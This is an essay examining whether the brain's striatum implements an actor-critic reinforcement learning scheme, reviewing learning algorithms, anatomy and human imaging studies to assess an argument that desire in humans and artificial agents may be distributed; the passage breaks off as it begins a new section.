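# The actor-critic account of the striatum as a precedent for distributed desire

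## The argument, the learning algorithm and the brain regions

The striatum is a large mass of nerve cells deep in the forebrain. Nearly the whole cerebral cortex sends signals to it, and its connections change as an animal learns what brings reward. Many neuroscientists describe that learning with a scheme from computer science called the actor-critic. In the best-known version, the lower part of the striatum (the ventral striatum) works as a *critic*, which predicts how much reward will follow from the current state. The upper part (the dorsal striatum) works as an *actor*, which selects actions. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, carries an error signal that corrects both.

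The scheme belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward by trial and error. Engineers also train artificial agents with actor-critic methods, so if the account of the striatum holds, some machines share part of their design with the human brain.

That possibility matters to philosophers who ask what a desire is. Suppose Ann wants coffee. If desiring includes both predicting reward and selecting actions, and her brain does these in different places, then her desire isn't located in any one place, even though people ordinarily speak of a desire as a single state. An artificial agent with a separate actor and critic could then have desires distributed in the same way.

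### The argument from precedent

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The ventral striatum is a critic and the dorsal striatum is an actor.
2. A critic and an actor each do part of what defines desire.
3. So separate systems jointly realize human desire.
4. Artificial actor-critic agents are like the human brain in the relevant respect.
5. So one may read the desires of those agents, if they have any, as distributed too.

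Philosophers often define a mental state by its role, meaning what typically causes it and what it does. The physical or computational state that fills the role *realizes* the mental state and is called its *realizer*. A fire alarm can be defined the same way, as anything that reacts to smoke by making a loud noise. Some alarms are a single box on the ceiling, while others have a sensor in the attic wired to a bell in the hall. Neither the sensor nor the bell is an alarm on its own, but together they realize one, which is *distributed realization*. By contrast, a house with a complete box upstairs and another downstairs has two alarms, each with its realizer in one place.

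Premise 1, about the two halves of the striatum, is empirical. Neuroscientists test it by recording from single cells, damaging or silencing one region and observing what the animal can no longer do, scanning people's brains, and tracing which cells connect to which. Premise 2, about what defines desire, cannot be tested this way, because whether predicting reward is part of wanting something depends on the correct theory of desire. Philosophers disagree about whether reward learning, the disposition to act or something else is central to desire.

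Step 3 follows from these two only if we also assume that the prediction and the tendency to act belong to *one* desire. Ann's brain might instead hold an expectation that coffee will be good and a separate habit of walking to the kitchen, with the expectation merely causing changes in the habit. Evidence for premise 4, the likeness between brains and artificial agents, comes from comparing their designs. Anyone with an artificial agent's code can find out where it stores its predictions and where it stores its policy, but it is harder to say which likenesses to the brain count.

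One could apply premise 2 directly to a machine without discussing the brain. The precedent has the narrower use of answering the suspicion that an agent is too disunited to want anything if one part of it predicts and another chooses. Human beings clearly want things, so if they are built this way, the suspicion is groundless. If premise 1 is false, the suspicion goes unanswered, but that would not be evidence against distributed desire in machines.

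The argument from precedent requires the brain to actually carry out the algorithm's computations, because a claim about realizers is a claim about which parts of the brain do what. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the subject for philosophers of mind, Haas allows readers to drop the assumption that the brain directly carries out these computations. She thinks the framework is still useful for thinking about how minds make decisions. That weaker position is sensible for many purposes, but it can't support the argument from precedent, since a description of behaviour can be useful without identifying any parts of the brain.

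### How an actor and a critic learn

At each moment, a reinforcement learning agent is in some *state* and takes some *action*. It then receives a *reward*, a number that is often zero, and arrives in a new state. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a state is the expected sum of rewards from that state onward. In Haas's example of how reward and value differ, drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself, while grinding the beans has value only because it leads to drinking the coffee.

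Learning from an outcome is hard when it comes long after the action that caused it. A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the mistake on move 12, but the loss alone doesn't show which move was wrong. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. The actor-critic algorithm is one solution. In *Silencing the critics*, Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv (2008) compare it to a chess player with a coach who comments on each move with the end of the game in mind.

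1. The agent is in state S. The critic holds an estimate V(S) of the reward still to come.
2. The actor selects an action *a* according to its policy.
3. The environment returns a reward r and a new state S′, for which the critic also holds an estimate, V(S′).
4. The system computes the *prediction error*, for which the usual symbol is the Greek letter delta:

   δ = r + V(S′) − V(S)

5. The critic corrects its estimate for the state just left, where the *learning rate* η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the correction:

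   new V(S) = old V(S) + ηδ

6. The actor corrects its preference h for the action it took in that state:

   new h(S, a) = old h(S, a) + ηδ

If the estimates are right, the reward expected from now on must equal the next reward plus the reward expected after that. V(S) should therefore equal r + V(S′) on average, and the error δ measures the difference between them. A learner can use this error to correct its estimates before the final outcome is known. Haas gives the example of a forecaster who on Monday predicts a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday a 60% chance. The forecaster can already correct the Monday method downwards on Tuesday, four days before anyone knows whether it rained. Methods that learn from the difference between successive predictions are called *temporal-difference learning*.

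Many versions add a discount so that distant rewards count for less. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, multiplies V(S′) by a factor γ of at most 1. The formulas above set γ to 1.

Now take one trial with numbers. A rat faces a lever, and its critic predicts 0.30 units of reward. The rat presses, a reward of 1 arrives and the trial ends. Nothing more can follow, so V(S′) is 0, and the error is

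δ = 1 + 0 − 0.30 = 0.70.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction rises by 0.07, from 0.30 to 0.37, and the preference for pressing also rises by 0.07. A common way to convert preferences into probabilities is the softmax rule, which makes the chance of an action proportional to the exponential of its preference. If the rat had two possible actions and was initially indifferent between them, the chance of pressing would rise from 50% to about 51.7%.

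If the next press is also rewarded, the error is 0.63, because the critic now predicts more, and the prediction rises to 0.433. If the next press is not rewarded, the error is −0.37, and both the prediction and the preference fall by 0.037. After a long run of rewards, the prediction is close to 1 and the error is close to 0, so the prediction and the preference barely change.

A learner without a critic could have handled the example so far, because the reward came straight after the action. The critic helps with earlier actions, which bring no immediate reward. Suppose a light comes on before the lever appears, the rat has to walk across the cage to reach the lever, and the critic's prediction for the light is still 0. When the rat arrives at the lever, no reward has come, but the lever now has a value of 0.37, so the error is 0 + 0.37 − 0 = 0.37. The preference for walking across goes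 up by 0.037, so the actor has learned from a change in prediction alone. Over many trials, this carries credit backwards from the reward to the early moves that made it possible.

The critic's estimate and the actor's preference are different quantities, although both moved by 0.07 in the first trial. Suppose the rat now has a left lever that gives a reward of 1 and a right lever that gives 0.2, and it presses each half the time. The critic has one estimate for the whole situation, which settles at the average, 0.6. Pressing left then produces an error of +0.4 and pressing right an error of −0.4, so the preference for left rises and the preference for right falls, even though the right lever also gives some reward. The critic's estimate is a forecast in units of reward, while the actor's preferences affect the choice only through the differences between them.

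This division of labour makes the algorithm interesting for the theory of desire. *Tamping Ramping*, a paper on dopamine signals in the ventral striatum, explains that values and policy sit in separate memory structures. Takahashi and colleagues point out that the environment receives only the actor's output, while rewards from the environment go only to the critic. The actor has access to reward only through the error signal. A defender of premise 2 must also accept an asymmetry between the two components. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, note that the policy alone ultimately determines the decisions, while the agent needs state values to *learn* a good policy. If the critic were removed from a fully trained agent of this simple kind, the agent would behave as before until circumstances changed and it had to learn again.

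Authors disagree about whether the critic includes the calculation of the error. Takahashi and colleagues include it because they regard the error, not the state value, as the criticism. Others limit the critic to the value estimates and treat the error as a separate component. The second usage fits the brain better, because the proposal places the value estimates in the ventral striatum and the calculation of the error in the midbrain. Below, "critic" means the part that estimates value.

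Artificial agents usually replace the two tables of numbers with neural networks, one that outputs a policy and one that outputs a value. Jensen derives this design from a simpler method, REINFORCE, which has no critic. REINFORCE makes the actions in a run more likely in proportion to the reward that the run earned. It works on average, but the updates are noisy and learning can be slow. Subtracting the predicted value V(S) from the reward leaves the average update unchanged and can make it much less noisy. A further shortcut replaces the actual later rewards with the estimate r + γV(S′), and the quantity that then drives learning is the familiar δ. The policy network's parameters θ change according to

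Δθ ∝ δ ∇ log π(a|S),

where π(a|S) is the probability of the chosen action and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to shift the parameters so as to raise it. A positive error makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, just as with the rat. The shortcut has a price, since a critic with wrong estimates now biases the actor's learning. In this derivation the critic comes in as a means of reducing noise, and an actor can in principle learn without one. Whoever wants to count the critic as part of an artificial agent's desires has to reckon with that.

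### Why Q-learning needs no separate actor

An agent can learn the same tasks with a single store. In *Q-learning*, the agent keeps one table with an entry Q(S, a) for each action in each state, and the entry estimates the total future reward from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. These entries are *action values*, in contrast to the critic's *state values*. The update is

new Q(S, a) = old Q(S, a) + η [r + γ max Q(S′, a′) − old Q(S, a)],

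where "max" picks out the best entry for the new state. To choose, the agent simply reads the table. It takes the action with the highest entry, with some randomness added so that it keeps exploring: either a random action on a small fraction of occasions, or the softmax rule applied to the entries. The prediction and the basis for choice are one and the same number.

When the first trial is repeated with this design, the entry for pressing the lever starts at 0.30. A reward of 1 arrives and the trial ends, so the error is 0.70 and the entry rises to 0.37. An observer who saw only the rat's presses would have little evidence of which design it used. Both designs repeat actions that turned out better than predicted, drop actions that turned out worse, and pass credit back from late rewards to early moves. In the cage with two levers, a rat with either design ends up pressing left.

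Recordings of an error signal in the brain could distinguish a Q-learner from an actor-critic even when the two behave the same way. Once the Q-learner has learned the levers, it predicts a reward of 1 for the left-hand lever and 0.2 for the right-hand one, so pressing the right-hand lever and receiving 0.2 produces no error. While the actor-critic still presses each lever half the time, the same press produces an error of −0.4, because its critic predicts the average reward of 0.6.

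Behaviour sometimes distinguishes one algorithm from another, but not by whether the algorithm uses one store or two. Jensen simulated a walker on a grid with a cliff along one edge, where the walker lost 100 points for falling and earned 50 for reaching the goal. When the walker took a random step 30% of the time, Q-learning produced a route right along the edge, because it values each step as though all later steps will be the best ones. A close relative, SARSA, kept a safe distance, because it takes the walker's actual behaviour into account, including the random steps. Both algorithms use a single table of action values. An actor-critic would probably avoid the edge as SARSA does, since its critic also evaluates the policy that the actor really follows. An animal's caution on a ledge therefore wouldn't show whether its brain has one store or two.

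If the brain learns by something like Q-learning, the same stored quantity both predicts reward and guides choice, and the human precedent for separating the two disappears. Takahashi and colleagues concede that the actor-critic is neither the only solution to the credit assignment problem nor the most efficient. Jensen reports that in studies of animals choosing between options of different value, the firing of dopamine cells fit the prediction errors of Q-learning in one case and of SARSA in another. Because either design can learn well, support for premise 1 has to come from anatomy and from what cells and regions do.

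### The striatum and its connections

The striatum receives most of the input to the *basal ganglia*, a group of connected structures beneath the cortex that help select and learn actions. *Actor–critic models of the basal ganglia* (Joel, Niv and Ruppin, 2002) uses the common anatomical division of the striatum into dorsal and ventral parts. The dorsal striatum comprises most of the caudate nucleus and putamen. The ventral striatum comprises the nucleus accumbens and the lowest, innermost parts of the caudate and putamen. The caudate and putamen are not clearly separate in rats, so rat researchers refer instead to the *dorsomedial* striatum, which corresponds to the caudate, and the *dorsolateral* striatum, which corresponds to the putamen. The nucleus accumbens has an inner core and a surrounding shell.

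About 90% of the cells in the striatum are medium spiny neurons, according to *Where Actions Meet Outcomes*, a paper on the circuits that link the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia. These cells both receive the striatum's input and send its output. Their input depends on their location. The ventral striatum gets much of its input from the amygdala and hippocampus, which can convey emotional value and context, and from parts of the prefrontal cortex. The dorsomedial striatum is part of a circuit with the association areas of the cortex, and the dorsolateral striatum is part of one with the sensory and motor areas. Based on inputs alone, the ventral part is well placed to estimate how promising a situation is, and the dorsolateral part to influence movement.

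The striatum's main output forms a loop in which its cells project to the output nuclei of the basal ganglia, which project to the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, which exchanges signals with the frontal cortex. Signals from the striatum reach the output nuclei by two pathways. The direct pathway runs straight there, while the indirect pathway first passes through the outer part of the globus pallidus and the subthalamic nucleus. *Safety out of control*, a paper on dopamine and defensive behaviour, sets out the classical view of the dorsal striatum, in which the direct pathway promotes behaviour and the indirect pathway suppresses it. The striatal cells that begin the direct pathway carry D1 dopamine receptors and those that begin the indirect pathway carry D2 receptors, which would let dopamine affect each pathway differently.

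Dopamine comes from two neighbouring groups of cells in the midbrain. The ventral tegmental area supplies the ventral striatum, and the substantia nigra pars compacta supplies the dorsal striatum. In both parts of the striatum, dopamine affects how readily the connections from cortex grow stronger or weaker. Dopamine is therefore a candidate for the δ in the formulas, and these connections are candidates for V and h.

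The striatum also sends signals back to the dopamine cells. Takahashi and colleagues stress that the ventral striatum in particular projects both to the dopamine cells that supply it and to those that supply the dorsal striatum. The algorithm requires such a connection because the critic's predictions have to enter both the error that trains the critic and the error that trains the actor.

### Which learning and which choices the account covers

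Psychologists distinguish two kinds of learning from reward, which fit the critic and the actor well. In *Pavlovian* learning, an animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome. Pavlov's dogs heard a signal that was followed by food whatever they did, and after a while the signal alone made them salivate. In *instrumental* learning, an animal learns that its own action produces an outcome, as when a rat presses a lever for food. A critic can learn in both situations because it needs only states and rewards, but an actor has something to learn only when its action affects the outcome. Experimenters can therefore look for one region that tracks predictions in both kinds of task and another that becomes involved only when the subject has to act. A 2004 imaging study used this approach to assign the two roles to brain regions in people. Authors differ in how confident they are about the assignment.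 *Safety out of control* links the critic to Pavlovian prediction in the ventral striatum but describes the actor's location in the dorsal striatum as tentative.

The other distinction, between *model-based* and *model-free* choice, limits the account. In model-based choice, the agent uses a model of the world to work out what each action would lead to, step by step, and how good the result would be at present. In model-free choice, it relies on stored values or action tendencies. Standard actor-critic learning and Q-learning are both model-free. In the trade-off Daw and colleagues describe, searching a model soon becomes impractical because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step, while stored values are quick to use but slow to revise. Suppose a rat learned to press a lever for food when hungry and has now eaten its fill. It will stop pressing at once if it chooses from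 a model, because the model includes how little the food is worth to it now. If it relies on stored tendencies, it will keep pressing until new experience weakens them.

Real rats do both, depending on factors such as how long they have trained, and Daw and colleagues conclude that the actor-critic is "at best an incomplete theory of action selection". The dorsal striatum appears to take part in both kinds of choice. Jensen, surveying later work, associates the dorsolateral striatum with model-free learning, and the dorsomedial striatum, prefrontal cortex and hippocampus with model-based decisions. Takahashi and colleagues had already narrowed the proposed actor to the dorsolateral part for this reason. Premise 1 is therefore too broad. A more careful version would be that the ventral striatum is the critic, and the *dorsolateral* striatum the actor, in the brain's model-free system.

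Counting the model-based system as a third part of the same distributed desire requires further argument. Daw and colleagues treat the model-based and model-free systems as competing methods of estimating the long-run worth of each action, and each can produce a recommendation when the other produces none or a different one. The two systems are therefore closer to two complete fire alarms in one house than to the sensor and bell of a single alarm.

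## How critic and actor were assigned to two regions

In one of the first actor-critic models of the striatum, published in 1995, Houk, Adams and Barto assigned the two roles to two kinds of tissue within the dorsal striatum. The critic was the small islands called *striosomes*, and the actor was the *matrix* that surrounds them. The earliest models did not divide the striatum into a lower (ventral) and an upper (dorsal) part. The version that does had a different starting point, and much of the human evidence for it comes from brain scans of people learning to win juice or money.

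### Striosomes as critic, matrix as actor

The 1995 model offered an explanation for how dopamine cells fire. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues had recorded from these cells in monkeys during training. At first the cells fired a burst when a reward arrived. With practice the burst moved to the stimulus that predicted the reward, and the reward no longer produced one. As a critic learns, the prediction error δ moves in the same way.

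To compute δ = r + V(S′) − V(S), the brain has to add the reward to the new prediction and subtract the old one. In the model, as Joel and colleagues describe it, the dopamine cells do this sum by combining three inputs:

- The reward r is an excitatory signal, which the model takes to come from the lateral hypothalamus, deep in the brain.
- The new prediction V(S′) is a brief excitation, which the striosomes send by an indirect route through the subthalamic nucleus.
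- The old prediction V(S) is a prolonged inhibition, which the striosomes send directly.

Suppose a monkey has learned that a light predicts juice. When the light comes on, the monkey's striosome cells fire, which briefly excites the dopamine cells and makes them fire a burst. The striosome cells also inhibit the dopamine cells, and this inhibition lasts longer than the excitation. When the juice arrives, the hypothalamus excites the dopamine cells, but the inhibition cancels this excitation, so they don't fire a burst. The striosome cells came to respond to the light because earlier bursts of dopamine strengthened their connections from the cortex.

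The model could not explain why dopamine cells fall silent, or nearly so, at the moment when expected juice fails to come, because slow, steady inhibition cannot produce a dip at a precise moment. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski solved this problem in 1996 by representing the light with a separate component for each moment after it comes on. Learning could then attach the prediction to the component that is active when the juice is due. Several later models used the same principle with different cells.

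Houk and his co-authors described the actor in much less detail than the critic. In their scheme, the matrix works with the subthalamic nucleus, the globus pallidus, the thalamus and the frontal cortex to produce commands for actions, or plans that other systems turn into commands. They allowed that these signals might instead mark an important context.

Later modellers who favoured the actor-critic account did not agree on where the critic was located. Brown, Bullock and Grossberg (1999) used striosomes in both the dorsal and the ventral striatum to supply the timed inhibition. In the same year, Contreras-Vidal and Schultz routed the excitation through the matrix, which was supposed to be the actor. The critic had originally made its forecasts without regard to particular actions, but Suri, Bargas and Arbib (2001) gave it information about intended and actual actions, so that it learned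 what actions lead to as well as what stimuli predict.

Joel and colleagues doubted that the anatomy suits any of these critics, but some later findings support the striosome proposal. Amemori, Graybiel and Amemori (2021), in *Causal Evidence for Induction of Pessimistic Decision-Making in Primates*, review rodent experiments showing that striosomes in the front of the striatum project directly to dopamine cells, as the subtraction requires. They also describe their own work with monkeys that accepted or refused offers combining a reward with an unpleasant puff of air to the face. Electrical stimulation of the anterior cingulate cortex changed the monkeys' decisions at 13 of 93 sites, always towards refusing. Tracing showed that such sites send signals preferentially, though not only, to striosomes. In rats, silencing a similar pathway made the animals choose chocolate milk under a bright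 light, which rats dislike, over diluted milk in dim light more often. Activating the pathway had the opposite effect.

These results connect the striosomes with weighing good outcomes against bad ones, which seems like the critic's role. They fit the simple algorithm less well, because its critic affects choices only through learning, whereas interfering with the pathway changed the choices themselves. The monkeys' choices shifted gradually, however, so learning may have contributed.

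If Houk and his colleagues were right, a critic and an actor lie side by side throughout the dorsal striatum. Premise 1 would then be false as stated, but the human precedent would still hold. Two systems can be distinct because their cells have different connections and do different jobs, even if those cells are packed closely together.

### From tissue types to regions

*Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning* (O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues, 2004) credits the ventral-dorsal version to the 1996 paper by Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski. In this version, dopamine trains predictions of reward in the ventral striatum and associations between stimuli and responses in the dorsal striatum.

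The proposal explained a difference researchers had already observed between the regions. Studies of brain damage and human imaging had linked the ventral striatum to reward and motivation, and the dorsal striatum to the control of movement and thought, particularly to learning which response to make to which stimulus. The striosome model had explained the timing of single dopamine cells' firing, whereas the regional version explained why damage in different places has different effects. The regional version was also easier to study with imaging, because a scanner that cannot pick out a striosome can easily distinguish the nucleus accumbens from most of the caudate.

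### The juice experiment

O'Doherty and colleagues tested the regional version with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. Participants chose between two abstract pictures, one that brought fruit juice 60% of the time and one that brought it 30% of the time. The pictures swapped sides at random, so participants had to learn which picture, rather than which button, was more likely to bring juice. On other trials, they chose between two different pictures that brought a tasteless liquid with the same odds, which controlled for swallowing and the sensation of fluid in the mouth.

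The researchers compared this instrumental task with a Pavlovian one that used the same pictures, liquids and odds. In the Pavlovian task the computer chose a picture, and the participant only pressed a button to indicate which one. Both tasks involved looking, pressing and tasting, and in both a person could learn to predict juice. Only the instrumental task gave an actor anything to learn. If the critic is in the ventral striatum and the actor in the dorsal striatum, the ventral striatum should show prediction errors in both tasks, and the dorsal striatum should show stronger ones when the participant chooses.

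Participants learned the instrumental task. They chose the better picture 1.92 times as often as the worse one, close to the 2:1 ratio of the pictures' reward odds, and showed no preference between the pictures that brought tasteless liquid. The evidence that they learned the Pavlovian task is weaker because they made no choices that could show learning. By the second half they responded faster on juice trials than on neutral ones, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

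The researchers used a learning model to calculate the prediction error on every trial, both when the pictures appeared and when the liquid arrived. They then looked for places in the striatum where the scanner's signal rose and fell with the calculated errors. The peaks they found are listed below with their z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a result lies from what chance would produce. A z-score of about 3.1 corresponds to their threshold of p = 0.001.

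| Comparison | Place of the peak | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chooses | Left ventral putamen | 3.98 |
| Computer chooses | Right ventral putamen | 4.17 |
| Participant chooses | Right nucleus accumbens | 3.43 |
| Participant chooses | Left anterior caudate | 3.84 |
| Common to both tasks | Left ventral putamen | 3.73 |
| Common to both tasks | Right ventral putamen | 3.54 |
| Common to both tasks | Right nucleus accumbens | 3.21 |
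| Stronger when the participant chooses | Left anterior caudate | 3.78 |

The ventral putamen and the nucleus accumbens both belong to the ventral striatum, so the critic's region responded in both tasks. The anterior caudate, which O'Doherty and colleagues count as dorsal, showed no significant response when the computer chose, even at the looser threshold of p = 0.01. The direct comparison in the last row is the strongest part of this result, because a signal could pass the threshold in one task and miss it in the other while differing very little between them.

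The hypothesis predicted this pattern, and the control task was good. However, the printed report does not state the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how much to trust peaks that are not far above the threshold. Participants may also have paid less attention when the computer chose for them, in which case a region that responds to involvement in the task could be mistaken for an actor.

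### What an error signal can identify

The scanner detected prediction errors, which both the actor and the critic receive. It did not detect the state values or the policy, the two stores that would fill the roles in a desire. O'Doherty and colleagues therefore inferred each region's function from the conditions under which errors appeared there.

That inference needs a further assumption. If the dopamine cells broadcast one error to the whole striatum, as in the simplest version of the algorithm, the dorsal part should have received it in the Pavlovian task too, even if it didn't use it. The signal may have been missing from the caudate because the dorsal striatum gets its own error, or because the scanner detected what the tissue did with the error rather than the error's arrival, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

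Nor did the researchers calculate their errors from a standard actor-critic. They used *advantage learning*, a related method. The advantage of an action is its action value minus the value of the state, or how much better the action is than what the agent can expect on average. Suppose a participant knows the odds and chooses the better picture twice as often as the worse one. The expected amount of juice on a trial, taking one squirt as 1, is then

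V = (2/3 × 0.6) + (1/3 × 0.3) = 0.5.

The better picture has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 and the worse one 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. An advantage learner has two stores, as an actor-critic does, but it chooses using forecasts in units of reward, unlike the preferences of a pure actor. O'Doherty and colleagues accept this looser kind of actor, which they describe as keeping information about the rewarding outcomes of actions. They leave open whether the dorsal striatum links stimuli to responses alone or to responses together with their rewards.

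This difference matters for the theory of desire. If the dorsal striatum stores how much reward each action brings, it already does some predicting, so the division between a part that predicts and a part that chooses is less clean. The dorsal striatum might even resemble a Q-learner's table of action values, while the ventral striatum separately records what stimuli predict. Such a brain could also produce the pattern in the caudate, because it would update its action values only when the person acts.

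The task does little to distinguish these designs. With the same odds and choices as before, a critic that predicts 0.5 makes an error of +0.5 when juice comes and −0.5 when it doesn't, whichever picture the participant chose. A Q-learner's errors are +0.4 or −0.6 for the better picture and +0.7 or −0.3 for the worse one. Over many trials, the two series of outcome errors have a correlation of about 0.96, so a region that followed one would appear to follow the other almost as well.

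O'Doherty and colleagues call the contributions of the two regions "partly dissociable" and note that striosomes and matrix are too small for their scans to resolve. Their results therefore can't exclude the 1995 model. If the striosomes of the dorsal striatum were a critic, the caudate should have shown some prediction error in the Pavlovian task as well, but a signal from such small islands of tissue could easily have been too weak to detect.

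The juice experiment found its dorsal signal in the caudate, but the more careful version of premise 1 places the model-free actor in the dorsolateral striatum, which corresponds to the putamen in humans. The result therefore supports a contrast between the ventral and dorsal striatum, but not the narrower claim that the actor is in the dorsolateral part.

### Learners, non-learners and patients

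If error signals in the dorsal striatum train an actor, people with stronger signals there should learn better. *Reinforcement Learning Signals in the Human Striatum Distinguish Learners from Nonlearners* (2007) reports a test of this on 29 people, who chose repeatedly among four options with different payoffs. About half of the people who attempt this task never come to favour the best option. A conference report on the work by Schonberg, Daw and colleagues, *Dorsal striatum activity is correlated with learning efficacy of subjects*, lists 17 learners and 12 non-learners.

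The learners showed clear error signals in both the ventral and the dorsal striatum. The signal in the right dorsal striatum was significantly stronger in learners than in non-learners (p < 0.001), and across all participants, those with a stronger dorsal signal tended to learn better. This is what one would expect if the dorsal striatum were an actor that needs error signals to improve.

It is less clear that the non-learners had a working critic and a faulty actor. The conference report describes a ventral signal in them, though only at the loose threshold of p < 0.05, while the later journal article describes a marked absence of error signals in the striatum. If the ventral signal was missing too, the failure was not confined to the supposed actor. The difference may also have a technical cause. The researchers calculated each person's errors from a model of that person's learning, and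 nearly random choices provide little information for such a model. Poor error estimates would weaken the match with the brain signal in every region.

Parkinson's disease allows a better test because it kills more of the dopamine cells that supply the dorsal striatum than of those that supply the ventral striatum. In its early stages, the dopamine terminals in the putamen work at less than half their normal level, while those in the caudate and the ventral striatum are nearly intact. In *Selective impairment of prediction error signaling in human dorsolateral but not ventral striatum*, Schonberg, O'Doherty and colleagues (2010) scanned 11 patients and compared the seven whose data were usable with 17 healthy people of about the same age.

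Participants played two slot machines, one of which paid out on 60% of plays and the other on 30%. They chose between the machines on 32 trials, and on another 64 they saw only one machine and had to play it. The researchers included so many forced trials so that everyone would learn the odds. They wanted the patients to play as well as the others, since any difference in brain signals might otherwise have resulted from a difference in behaviour.

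On the choice trials, the healthy group showed error signals in both the ventral and the dorsal striatum. The patients showed them in the ventral striatum but not in the dorsal striatum, even at p = 0.01. A direct comparison of the groups showed a weaker signal in the patients' left dorsal putamen and no difference in the ventral striatum. In a further test, the disease affected the dorsal region more than the ventral one (F = 6.48, p < 0.02). The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only seven patients, all on medication. Still, the pattern matches the known damage, and the weaker signal was in the putamen, where the narrower version of premise 1 puts the actor.

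The patients still chose as well as everyone else. If people learned which action to take only in the dorsal putamen, patients without a detectable error signal there should have struggled. Schonberg and colleagues suggest that the patients may have compensated, perhaps by learning from observation on the forced trials. Other work links this kind of learning to the medial temporal lobe. In harder tasks, Parkinson's patients do have trouble learning from reward. The experiment is good evidence that one region's error signal can fail while the other's persists, but much weaker evidence that the dorsal putamen selected the participants' actions.

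The results of the forced trials also fit poorly with the idea of a critic. Neither group showed prediction errors anywhere in the striatum when they had to play a given machine. A critic should keep learning on such trials, since the outcome can still be better or worse than expected, even for a player who knows the odds. Schonberg and colleagues mention that forced trials may not have engaged people enough, which is plausible because the button press involved no decision. But the Pavlovian task in the juice experiment required no decision either, and the ventral signal there was strong. One difference is that the juice was real, whereas the slot machines showed only pictures of banknotes.

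*Acute stress blunts prediction error signals in the dorsal striatum* reports that activity in both the dorsal striatum and the nucleus accumbens followed the size of prediction errors, and that acute stress reduced the dorsal signal. As with the patients, this shows that a region's signal can vary with a person's condition, but it doesn't establish what the region does.

### The pooled studies

A single scan can mislead, so it helps to check where many studies agree. In *Prediction Error in Reinforcement Learning*, Garrison, Erdeniz and Done (2012) screened 779 articles and kept 35 imaging studies that had searched the whole brain for prediction errors. These studies reported 446 peaks of activity in total. Garrison and colleagues treated each peak as a small cloud of likely locations, then looked for places where clouds from different studies overlapped more than they would by chance.

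If one critic serves both kinds of learning, Pavlovian and instrumental studies should agree in the ventral striatum and differ in the dorsal striatum. The pooled results were nearly the opposite. Both kinds of study showed prediction errors in the dorsomedial striatum on both sides of the brain. In the ventral striatum, they overlapped only in the left putamen. The nucleus accumbens, the main candidate for the critic, showed errors in instrumental studies but not in Pavlovian ones. Subtracting the Pavlovian map from the instrumental map left differences mostly in the ventral striatum. A separate analysis of nine further Pavlovian studies that had examined only selected regions also found no prediction errors in the accumbens.

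Part of the conflict with the juice experiment arises because researchers have no agreed boundary between the dorsal and ventral striatum. Garrison and colleagues count the caudate as dorsal only where it lies more than 7 mm above the zero level of the standard brain map. The two caudate peaks that O'Doherty and colleagues took as evidence for the actor lie at 0 and 2 mm, so both are ventral by the later definition. The most cited human evidence for a dorsal actor would then be evidence that part of the ventral striatum responds more when people choose, which would agree quite well with the pooled results.

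The absence of Pavlovian errors from the accumbens is harder to attribute to labelling, because Garrison and colleagues defined that structure with a generous box of fixed coordinates. However, the accumbens peak that O'Doherty and colleagues found in both tasks lies exactly on the edge of the box. A difference of a millimetre means little in a scan, so the two findings do not clearly contradict each other.

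The mix of studies in the Pavlovian group may matter more, because it included studies with punishments, such as electric shocks or losses. Punishment studies showed only two small clusters in the striatum, both on the left, while reward studies showed large clusters on both sides, including in the accumbens. Some of the difference between Pavlovian and instrumental learning could therefore be a difference between punishment and reward. The method also ignores how strong each peak was and gives more weight to studies that list several peaks for one patch of activity, and the subtraction used a lenient threshold.

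Garrison and colleagues could not separate model-free from model-based learning in their studies either. Separating them might not have supported the idea of a purely model-free critic, since Daw, Gershman and colleagues found in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011) that the error signal in the ventral striatum reflects both kinds of prediction.

These weaknesses make the meta-analysis less convincing, but they don't restore the original assignment, which predicted that the accumbens would respond to errors whether or not people had to act. The largest of these collections of evidence does not support that prediction. Garrison and colleagues conclude that the ventral striatum does not work as one critic for both kinds of learning, but they do not reject the actor-critic altogether. The striatum might contain several actor-critic pairs, or a critic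 spread over several regions, with the accumbens contributing more when a task calls for action. A defender of distributed desire could accept either arrangement, but could not keep premise 1 as it stands.

The need to act may itself increase activity in the ventral striatum. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, participants had to learn when to respond and when to hold back. Striatal activity rose with the value of responding and fell with the value of holding back. The researchers had earlier found that striatal activity before a response reflected whether the person had to act, not how good the situation was. A state value should not depend on whether it is best to press a button or sit still. The researchers warn against reading too much into the lack of an ordinary value signal, because they could not search for one in their experiment. The need to act is less of a concern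 in the juice experiment, since participants pressed a button in both tasks.

The human scans support a difference between the regions but not a neat division into critic and actor. The dorsal signal can weaken while the ventral one persists, and in several studies the dorsal signal has accompanied choosing or learning to choose well. The evidence that the ventral signal belongs to a general-purpose critic is mixed and depends heavily on which studies one includes and where one draws the regions' boundaries.

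In *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning*, Colas, Pauli and colleagues (2017) designed a task to distinguish errors about the value of a state, which are typical of an actor-critic, from errors about the value of an action, which are typical of Q-learning. They scanned people at high resolution and concluded that the human brain uses distinct errors to learn both kinds of value. A critic needs state-value errors, so this result supports a critic better than the juice experiment could. But the action-value errors suggest that people also have a store like a Q-learner's, which is used for both predicting and choosing.

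## Whether the ventral striatum works as a critic

Prediction errors alone don't reveal a critic's stored predictions, so researchers look for those predictions by recording from single cells in animals. To find out what the predictions do, they damage, drug or stimulate the ventral striatum and watch how behaviour changes. Modellers still commonly start from the original assignment of the critic role to the ventral striatum, as *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* does in its introduction.

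### What a pure critic would do

The algorithm sets four requirements:

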